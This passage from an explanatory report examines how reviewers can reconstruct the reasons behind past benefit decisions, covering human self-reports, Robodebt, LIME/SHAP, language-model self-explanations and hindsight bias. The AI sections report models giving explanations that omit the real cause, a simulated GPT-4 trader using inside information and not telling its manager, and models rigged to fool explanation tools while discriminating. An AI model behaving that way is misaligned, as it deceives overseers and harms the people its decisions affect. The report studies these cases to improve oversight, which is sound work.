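An official could choose people at random and still find a valid ground for most of the decisions afterwards. The person affected also can't respond to a reason that keeps changing, and officials have less incentive to record their reasons if they can substitute others later.

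Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. A reviewer can accept that the missing receipts prove the Bulgarian man owed the tax. To accept the large deduction as the reason for the check, the reviewer needs evidence that links it to the official's choice, such as a flag that predates the list or proof that officials checked other people with the same deduction equally often. Without it, the reviewer should write that the return contained a valid ground for a check and that nobody knows whether the official acted on it.

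## Asking officials and language models to explain past decisions

A reviewer who has found a possible reason for the decision in the file can ask the official whether it was the real one. The answer is testimony, and its value depends on whether the official ever knew the real reason, how well they remember it, what they would lose by admitting it, and whether other evidence can confirm their answer.

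The official who picked the Bulgarian man's tax return might say they did so because of the €6,000 deduction for gifts. Perhaps 95% of officials who really picked the return for that reason would say so. But perhaps 80% of officials who picked it from a list of Bulgarians would say the same, to avoid blame or because they had forgotten the list. The likelihood ratio would then be only 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2. Testimony is stronger evidence when the reviewer can check it against something the witness does not control, as with the two alphabetical RAM lists that their author called a software test.

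### How well people know their own reasons

Even an honest official with a good memory may never have known what really caused a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

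In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by remembering the cause. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An official who stopped a benefit because a parent had not replied would probably say so, but an official influenced by the parent's foreign name would probably also cite the missing reply, and might believe that was the reason.

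The experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected mistakes. Newell and Shanks (2014) offer another explanation for the stocking result in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They argue that shoppers compared the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Shoppers who did this would end up choosing the pair on the right even though they were judging quality, so they would be correct to deny that position had guided them. A commentary published with the article adds that because the stockings were identical, shoppers had no good reason to report, which makes the task a poor test of people who do have one.

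In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided part of this problem by using a task in which they knew each person's actual choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers included suspicions voiced afterwards. They explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had.

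A reviewer therefore can't identify a false explanation by how confident it sounds. But picking a face has no consequences, and asking "why?" may invite people to make something up. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports a repeat of the experiment with a different kind of interview. The interviewer left one swapped photograph per person face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person recall, step by step, what they had looked at and when they had decided, without asking why. People then detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after the ordinary question. The interviewer knew which photographs were false, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints. Noticing a swap also proves only that people remember what they chose, so their reasons could still be false.

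*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine respects, such as size and traffic noise, and then stated how much each respect had mattered. The researchers calculated the real weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between stated and real weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match). Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well than the person did, so participants evidently knew something about themselves that observers could not see.

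They had also been told to pay attention to how they chose, and they answered right afterwards. A caseworker questioned in 2026 about a benefit stopped in 2014 has neither advantage. A reviewer can still use the comparison with observers by giving the file to a colleague who had no part in the case and asking why the office probably stopped the benefit. If the colleague gives the same explanation as the caseworker, the caseworker may have inferred it from the file.

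### Checking Robodebt witnesses against documents

The Robodebt Royal Commission questioned ministers and officials about events up to eight years earlier, and could compare their answers with emails, drafts and signed briefings. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, testified that officials had told him income averaging was an established practice. A briefing he signed in February 2015 included advice that the law would have to change, but the proposal sent to cabinet soon after said no change was needed. The Commission rejected his evidence about established practice as untrue. Morrison disputed the finding, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared him of corrupt conduct.

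Dated versions of a document can show when a warning disappeared and who was handling the text at the time, but not why it disappeared or what people said aloud. In the Robodebt case, that gap was partly deliberate. A notice by a records managers' association, RIMPA's *Record-Keeping Deficiencies Exposed in Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), recounts testimony by Renée Leon, who ran the Department of Human Services from 2017, that ministers' expectations discouraged clear written briefs on sensitive matters. In such a department, the absence of a written warning is weak evidence that nobody gave one. An inquiry then has to choose between two people's memories of a conversation, and both people may have something to lose.

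### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a risk model's score. Two common methods are LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

To explain one parent's score, LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the parent's data, with a different income in one and a different address in another. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula adds up a contribution from each input, and LIME reports these contributions as the explanation.

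SHAP starts from the average score and measures how the score changes as the software fills in the parent's details one by one. For details not yet filled in, it uses values from other people's records and averages the results. Here is an invented model with two inputs:

| Parent's details filled in | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Nationality only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

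Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.25. Nationality adds 0.10 or 0.20, so it gets 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70.

A Dutch parent with the same income could have scored less than 0.55, the result of subtracting the SHAP value for nationality (0.15) from this parent's score (0.70). Suppose nine in ten people in the records are Dutch and everyone else gets the same score as this parent. The 0.50 in the table is then an average of 0.70 for one person in ten and the Dutch score for the other nine, so the Dutch score is about 0.48. If the office checks everyone above 0.50, nationality decided whether it checked this parent, but the subtraction would wrongly imply that it would have checked a Dutch parent too.

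Both methods work by running the model many times. If the office has overwritten the 2016 version, the methods can explain only how the present version would score the parent. They can't recover the old weights, and a reader who sees a neat chart of contributions may not realize that it describes a different model.

The explanation can be misleading even when the right model is available. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on artificial copies of a person's data, which often look unlike any real person. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that could recognise these copies. The models discriminated openly against real people, for example by deciding on race alone, but based their decisions about the copies on a harmless input, so the explanations pointed to that input. This worked very well against LIME and less consistently against SHAP.

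Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja showed in 2021 that more realistic copies make this trick harder, because a rigged model has difficulty distinguishing them from real data. A more basic limitation, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024, is that for complex models, methods like SHAP can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether a change in one input would lower the score. A reviewer who has the model can answer that question directly by changing the input and running the model again.

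### What a language model can report about itself

If an office used a language model to recommend a refusal, a reviewer can also ask the model why. As with any question asked after a replay, the model generates a new answer rather than recalling the original run. Without the old request, it has nothing to explain. If the reviewer supplies the request and the recommendation, the model can process them, but it is working from text that an outsider could also read.

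The model may still have an advantage if the same version receives the same text again, because it recalculates much the same internal values and its explanation could draw on them. Researchers call this privileged access, and a newer version would not have it.

In several experiments, language models gave explanations that left out the real cause of their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 test in which the correct answer to every sample question was the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions too, but generally gave other reasons for their answers. In later tests, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The models produced those traces when they answered, so even a record of a model's reasoning made at the time can omit what changed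 the result.

There is also evidence that explanations contain useful information. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked each to explain its answer. Other models then predicted how the first would answer about a real, slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

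gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the error rate falls from 30% to 21%, a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger, which is some evidence that models have privileged access to how they reach their answers.

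However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing the principle of not intervening, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Mayne and colleagues found that most misleading explanations did not involve sex or race. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation. These were yes-or-no questions about short profiles, so the percentages may not apply to a long benefit file.

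Researchers still disagree about whether models have access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models could describe their internal states accurately, but not consistently. In one test, researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal values and asked whether it detected anything. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ran a similar test on four other models and included cases where only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those cases too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual. The same paper describes a stronger result by Plunkett and colleagues from 2025, who trained models to choose according to random weights without telling them the weights. The models' reports of those weights correlated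 with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. This is a little below what people managed for films, though the models may have been reporting stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is not universal or reliable. That is not enough to accept the model's account of a single past refusal without testing it.

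An office might instead ask a language model to explain what some other system did. The model has no privileged access to that system's workings, and its explanations can be poor. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three older models 20 clearly wrong actions by another system in a task involving electricity supply. Two of the models confidently justified 16 of the actions, and the third justified 19. The figures they cited were correct, so a reviewer who checked only the facts in the explanations would have found no error.

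### Trading agents whose accounts were false

Companies now let language-model agents buy and sell shares, and people may need to know why an agent made a bad trade, just as they may need to know why a benefit was refused. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026), collects cases in which the agent's own account was wrong. In one simulation, GPT-4 traded shares under pressure and was given inside information. It used the information more often than not, and usually did not tell its manager that this was the reason for the trade. One test, in a contest with real money, found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. A study of financial classification tasks used SHAP to check which inputs drove the models' answers, and found that they did not match the inputs the models named.

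In an experiment on price-fixing, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the reason was acceptable, as well as whether the explanation is true.

Most of these cases come from simulations designed to tempt or test an agent, so they do not show how often agents misstate their reasons in ordinary use. But they show that a plausible explanation can be false, and Ren and colleagues therefore rank an agent's explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, equivalent to what a company's managers tell an auditor. Above it, in ascending order, they place logs, rerunning the decision, inspecting the model, and outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trade.

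### Testing an explanation by changing the input it names

Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. A file may contain hundreds of facts, and an explanation that cites one of them gives the reviewer a hypothesis. The reviewer can test it by changing only that fact and seeing whether the result changes.

In the earlier example, a language model refused an application in 82 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 after the reviewer deleted the applicant's nationality. Suppose the model's explanation for the refusal is a missing payslip. The reviewer adds a payslip and gets 80 refusals. The drop from 82 to 80 could easily be chance, so the payslip probably mattered little, and less than the nationality, which the explanation did not mention. The reviewer should also test inputs that no explanation mentioned, especially those the law forbids the office to use.

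*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to suggest an edit that would reverse their answer, and counts the explanation as faithful only if the edit actually reverses it.

The reviewer also has to remove every trace of the input. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a fake headline about a share on Monday, stores the belief that the company is doing well, and buys shares later in the week. Deleting the headline and rerunning only the later purchase would change nothing, because the belief would still be in the agent's memory. In the Dutch risk model, the age of a person's citizen number could stand in for a deleted nationality.

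A reviewer can't rerun an official's decision, but can sometimes check her explanation against her decisions in similar cases. Suppose a caseworker says she stopped a benefit because the parent had not replied. The reviewer finds 50 parents among her cases from the same months who had not replied and 50 similar parents who had. If she stopped the benefit for 47 of the first group and 12 of the second, her explanation fits her practice. If she stopped it for 47 of the first and 45 of the second, the missing reply made little difference, even if she sincerely remembers it as the reason. The two groups may differ in other ways, and a pattern across 100 cases can't prove what happened in one. The reviewer should therefore describe her account as consistent or inconsistent with her other decisions, not as true or false.

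## How knowledge of the outcome distorts a review, and what reduces it

Reviewers, like officials, can be wrong about what influenced them. They usually know how a case ended, and that knowledge can change how they interpret the file without their noticing.

Suppose a benefits office's software stops a parent's childcare benefit when the parent answers neither a request for information nor a reminder. In earlier years, 5% of such parents turned out to be entitled to the benefit. The software stops one mother's benefit, so she can't pay the nursery and loses her job. The office later learns that she was in hospital when the letters came and was entitled all along.

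A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks this result was easier to predict than it was, and might estimate a 10% chance that such a parent was entitled to the benefit. A reviewer with outcome bias can accept the correct figure of 5% but still wrongly rate the decision about the mother as worse than the same decision about a neighbour who also failed to reply and turned out to have moved abroad. The software applied one rule to the same information in both cases, so the two decisions are equally good or bad under the ex ante standard. The reviewer may well think that no office should stop a benefit automatically when one in 20 of the parents is entitled to it, but that criticism applies to the neighbour's case too.

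### Why missing records make both biases worse

If the office had written down the 5% when it adopted the rule, the reviewer could use that figure. Without that record, the reviewer, who already knows what happened, has to guess what the office expected.

Knowing the outcome also distorts officials' memories of what they expected, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that established hindsight bias, describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. An official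 who says in 2026 that a rule from 2014 always looked risky may be making the same mistake.

The records that survive can also mislead. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the warnings before Pearl Harbor that a signal looks perfectly clear after the disaster but has several conflicting meanings beforehand. In the mother's case, a reviewer might find a telephone note in which the nursery mentions that she is ill. The note now looks like an obvious warning, but on the day an official wrote it, it may have been one of several hundred, most of them about parents who were not entitled to anything. If only this note survives, the reviewer can't see how little it stood out.

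Outcome bias is also harder to detect when a file contains no reasoning trace. The reviewer can't judge the reasoning directly, and the result is one of the few clues left about how carefully the office worked. The reviewer may reasonably give the result some weight, but nobody can easily tell how much of that weight is bias.

### How far estimates move

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only this description. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, with a different outcome for each group. Three of those four sentences were false, so knowledge of the war could not explain the results.

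| Outcome of the war | Estimate by people who read no outcome | Estimate by people who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. Learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. Doubling the odds would turn the benefits office's 5% into nearly 10%. The effect on the odds was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for reviewers because they often review surprising cases.

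The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description said that the British officers had learned caution only after serious defeats. People who read that the British had won rated the importance of this sentence at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among people who read that the Gurkhas had won.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have done without it. Reviewers applying the ex ante standard have to do almost exactly the same thing. The students' estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who had not known the outcome. When other students tried to guess the answers of people who had not known, the gap was 8.7 points.

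In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and 24% said yes. They gave another group the same evidence about the risk, but added that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% found the city negligent. Most people who knew about the flood therefore condemned a choice that about three quarters of the first group would have made themselves.

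Hindsight bias is moderate on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At that size, a random person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, close to the later estimate.

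The average may overstate the bias in a review of benefit files, which are case histories and usually have bad outcomes. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, may be an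 earlier version of the same work, since both studies looked at depressive symptoms and have similar titles.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who learned the result of a scientific test became too confident that it would come out the same way again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that they found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. The bias is probably real, but its size varies so much between studies that no reviewing body can assume a standard figure for its own staff.

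Hindsight bias can also lead reviewers to make the wrong recommendations. If the mother's case looks obvious, it is natural to blame whoever missed it. Fischhoff argued that surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that punishing people for them without improving the system is unfair and self-defeating. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) repeats the warning that people who see no surprises in the past may face many in the future.

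### Rating the same decision by its result

To test for outcome bias alone, researchers have to fix the probabilities so that hindsight can't change them. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A heart operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

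Because the students might have suspected the physician of knowing something the description left out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple bets. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel settled the result, so he could have no hidden information about it. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

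Even the outcome of the option the man rejected affected the ratings. When he took the $200, people rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Knowing what a check would have found could similarly affect how a reviewer judges an office's decision not to check a claim.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). People judged the physician more harshly than the patient, but only when the operation failed. If the same is true of officials, who also decide for others, outcome bias will affect judgments of them more than judgments of people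 who decide for themselves. The study used only one medical story and had no group that saw no ending, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Professional reviewers are also influenced by knowing the outcome. Frederick Cheney helped to lead a long study of claims against American anaesthetists, which relied on independent reviewers to judge the standard of care. The investigators wanted to know whether those reviewers were biased, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of patient injury and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions between 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the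 purpose of the study.

Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a review of old benefit decisions, because experts judged short written files against their own idea of reasonable practice.

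### When a bad result is fair evidence

Hershey and Baron, two of the researchers who demonstrated outcome bias, criticised other studies for not showing that judging by results was a mistake (*Judgment by outcomes*, 1992). As their 1988 paper explained, if the decision-maker has information that the reviewer lacks, the result is evidence of what that information was. A death after an operation, for example, makes it somewhat more likely that the surgeon saw signs of danger and ignored them. This evidence is most useful when little else is available, or when the decision-maker has a motive to hide what they knew.

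This objection doesn't undermine the roulette experiment, because no relevant facts were hidden. It applies more to the anaesthetists' ratings. A short case summary leaves out a great deal, and a reviewer might reasonably infer from a permanent injury that the lapse in care was longer than the summary mentions. Some of the 31 points could therefore reflect inference rather than bias.

How much a bad result should lower a reviewer's opinion can be calculated. Suppose the benefits office's instructions told staff to telephone parents before the software stopped a payment, and no record shows whether anyone telephoned the mother. Suppose also that staff called 80% of such parents, and that the office wrongly stopped the benefit of 4% of the parents they called and 9% of those they didn't. Out of 1,000 parents, staff called 800, and 32 of them wrongly lost their benefit. Of the 200 they didn't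 call, 18 did. (The total of 50 matches the 5% from earlier years.) The chance that nobody called a parent who wrongly lost her benefit is:

18 ÷ (18 + 32) = 36%

Before learning the result, the reviewer should have put the chance at 20%, and the bad result justifies raising it to 36%. If the reviewer puts it at 60%, only the extra 24 points are bias. A good result should lower the estimate only slightly, to 182 ÷ 950, or about 19%. If a dated log shows that somebody did call, the result should not affect the answer to this question.

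The mother's job loss does not change the calculation. The reviewer already knows that an entitled parent lost her benefit. Her job loss would help to show whether anyone had called her only if parents whom nobody called were more likely to lose their jobs than parents whom staff called without success. The severity of the harm matters for compensation but is not evidence of carelessness here.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism was a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. An example is arguing that because careless offices produce bad results and this result is bad, this office was careless. That argument doesn't prove the office was careless, but it is a sound way to estimate how likely that is if the reviewer also counts the bad results of careful offices, as the calculation does by including the 32.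 Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. A reviewer does have to decide, because somebody's money or career may depend on it.

Results across many cases are much stronger evidence than a single result. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can properly change beliefs about similar future situations. An automated system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so its early results show how risky the later decisions are. Suppose the office learned in March that 15% of the parents who lost their benefit in January were entitled to it. A reviewer should then judge the January decisions by the old figure of 5% and the April decisions by the new one.

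### Judging algorithms, and using models as reviewers

Some experiments have looked at how results change people's opinion of an automated system. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. After each answer, a computer recommended one of the two pictures, and the participant could change their answer. When the computer was wrong, people's trust in it fell further if their own final answer was also wrong. The computer was wrong either way, so the extra loss of trust looks like outcome bias. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who followed a bad recommendation may have differed in other ways from those who ignored it.

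Knowledge of the harm may also affect whom people blame. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) found that when a decision seemed more harmful or less fair, people put more blame on those who had designed or used the AI system, but hardly any more on the system itself. A reviewer who knows that the mother lost her job may therefore judge the officials more severely without examining the software's rule.

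These studies provide limited evidence about reviews. Yang and colleagues measured trust, and Lima and colleagues measured blame. Neither team asked people to read an old file and judge whether an algorithm's decision was reasonable, so their results can't show how large the bias would be in that task.

An office could instead give the file to a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases known from research on people, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Most of the 30,000 tests use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were making management decisions, so the results do not show how much knowing the outcome of a benefit case would sway a current model.

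An office can measure how much the outcome affects a model's review by using the method of Caplan and colleagues and giving the model the same file once with a good ending and once with a bad one. A human reviewer can't forget an outcome, but the office can run a model on the file without the ending, record the answer, and start a new run with the ending included. This works less well for a famous scheme such as Robodebt, because the model's training data may already include the outcome.

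### Which remedies work

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the most reliable remedy, because it removes the cause of the bias instead of asking people to correct for it. In the flood study, 57% of the people who knew about the flood blamed the city, while 24% of those who didn't know would have paid for precautions. Hiding the outcome would move the first figure towards the second. The two versions of each anaesthetic case differed only in their endings, so the gap of about 30 points could not have arisen if the endings had been hidden.

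Hiding the result also removes any legitimate evidence it contains. This is another reason to have reviewers decide each case twice, first without the result and then with it, and to record how much they changed their minds. In the telephone example, anyone could compare that change with the 16 points that the result justifies.

A related remedy is to give reviewers only documents from before the decision. On its own, this does little for people who already know the result. Fischhoff's participants all had the same facts except for the sentence that gave the outcome, and that sentence was enough to change their estimates. The date on a document can also differ from the date the office learned what it says. A nursery invoice from 2012 may not have reached the office until 2016, while a memo from 2016 may describe a call that took place in 2012. It is better to sort the file by when the office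 received each piece of information.

Reviewers can often guess a hidden result from the fact that somebody has asked for a review. Mixing in cases that ended well makes this harder. It may also help reviewers who do know the results, if they see the same decision with both endings. Baron and Hershey had each student rate both versions of the heart operation, some distance apart in the list, while Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one. Both used the same scale:

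| Who decided on the operation | Gap when each person rated both endings (1988) | Gap when each person rated one ending (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| The patient | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The gap was smaller when people saw both endings, and many of the students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The comparison is rough, because the 1988 study had only 20 participants and the two groups were recruited very differently. The smaller gap fits a 2016 experiment by Sezer and colleagues, which Aiyer and colleagues describe. In that experiment, outcome bias was weaker when people considered several decision-makers together, or thought about what each had intended before judging them. For a benefits office, considering decisions together means reviewing the mother's file alongside the neighbour's.

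The evidence for fixing the criteria in advance is weaker. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers who had presented conference posters. Some had registered their plans before seeing their data, which many scientists believe protects against hindsight bias. Afterwards, they found their results about as expected as the others did (a correlation of −0.01). However, the researchers were describing their own work and were not randomly assigned to register a plan.

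Fixed criteria may still limit outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found that people rated arguments for a physician's choice to operate as more important when the result was good. A reviewer who has to apply weights set beforehand can't shift them like this. But Baron and Hershey did not find the same pattern for patients' choices or for decisions about medical tests, so changes in weighting can explain only part of the bias.

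The wording of the question may also matter. Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. People were more likely to say yes after a success, but relative to the spread of answers, the gap was less than half as large as the gap in their ratings of the decision. The study's registered plan did not include this comparison, but the result is a reason to ask reviewers what a typical official would have done before asking whether the decision was good.

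Thinking of other ways the case could have ended helps counter hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), concludes that considering alternative explanations can reduce it. In a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, 194 neuropsychologists read a patient's history with three possible diagnoses. Among those who learned which one was correct, fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason for each diagnosis. A reviewer of the mother's case could likewise write down one reason why a parent who does not reply might be entitled to the benefit and one why she might not.

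Asking for one or two alternative outcomes is enough, and asking for too many can make hindsight bias worse. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* explains that the size of the bias depends on how easily other outcomes come to mind. In 2002 Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten ways the British war with the Gurkhas could have ended differently. Those who had to find ten struggled, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable, and showed more hindsight bias.

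Warning people about hindsight bias does very little. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome reduced its effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be chance. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group instructions meant to counter hindsight, and it judged the city about as harshly as the group that knew the outcome but got no such instructions. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that didn't, although attempts to increase it worked. That average combines different techniques, so a few of them may help, such as listing one alternative.

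Reviewers can agree with a warning to ignore the outcome and still be influenced by it. When Baron and Hershey asked eight students, seven said that the outcome should not count, yet those seven still rated successful decisions higher. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and they also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Most of the others thought that the outcome should count. An office that trains its reviewers therefore has to explain why the ex ante standard excludes the result, but it should not expect the explanation to remove the bias.

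### Agencies that chose not to find out

A reviewer can make the opposite mistake by applying the ex ante standard too strictly. If reviewers consider only what an office knew, the office can protect itself by learning as little as possible. It can avoid sampling its decisions, drop a check that turns up awkward cases, or discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. One department head testified that ministers' expectations discouraged written warnings in the Robodebt case. The standard therefore has to include what the office could have learned with reasonable effort.

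The reviewer can test this with figures from before the decision. In the telephone example, a call lowers the chance of wrongly stopping a parent's benefit from 9% to 4%. If a call costs €10 in staff time and a wrongful stop costs a family €6,000 on average, the expected saving from each call is:

(0.09 − 0.04) × €6,000 = €300

Not calling was therefore unreasonable for every parent, including the neighbour who had moved abroad. The calculation doesn't use what happened to the mother, so hindsight about her case can't affect it. If the office never measured the 9% and the 4%, the reviewer can estimate them from a random sample of its decisions from that period, since the office could have drawn the same sample then.

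A reviewer should also place each warning on a timeline and judge the decisions made after it by a higher standard than those made before it. Australian officials who raised debts by income averaging in 2016 could perhaps say that nobody had ruled against the method. They could no longer say so from April 2017, because a tribunal member had begun to rule that averaging alone did not prove a debt.

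Hindsight bias can also affect the judgment that an agency should have looked harder, because the one check that would have caught the problem seems obvious afterwards. A safer test is whether the agency did what it or similar offices were already doing at the time. HMRC fails this test on its child benefit suspensions, because its pilot had included the payroll check that it left out in 2025.

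## Who bears the loss when the facts cannot be established

After all these steps, a reviewer may still not know whether a decision was sound. Either the person affected or the public then has to bear the risk of a wrong result. The office may refuse to pay and leave someone it harmed with nothing, or it may pay and use public money to compensate someone it never harmed.

When the evidence can't settle a case, a default rule determines who wins. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays open. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, which in most civil cases means "more likely than not". An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party because that party destroyed or withheld evidence. A presumption makes a court accept one fact once someone has established another, usually until the other side disproves the presumed fact.

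### When to pay a doubtful claim

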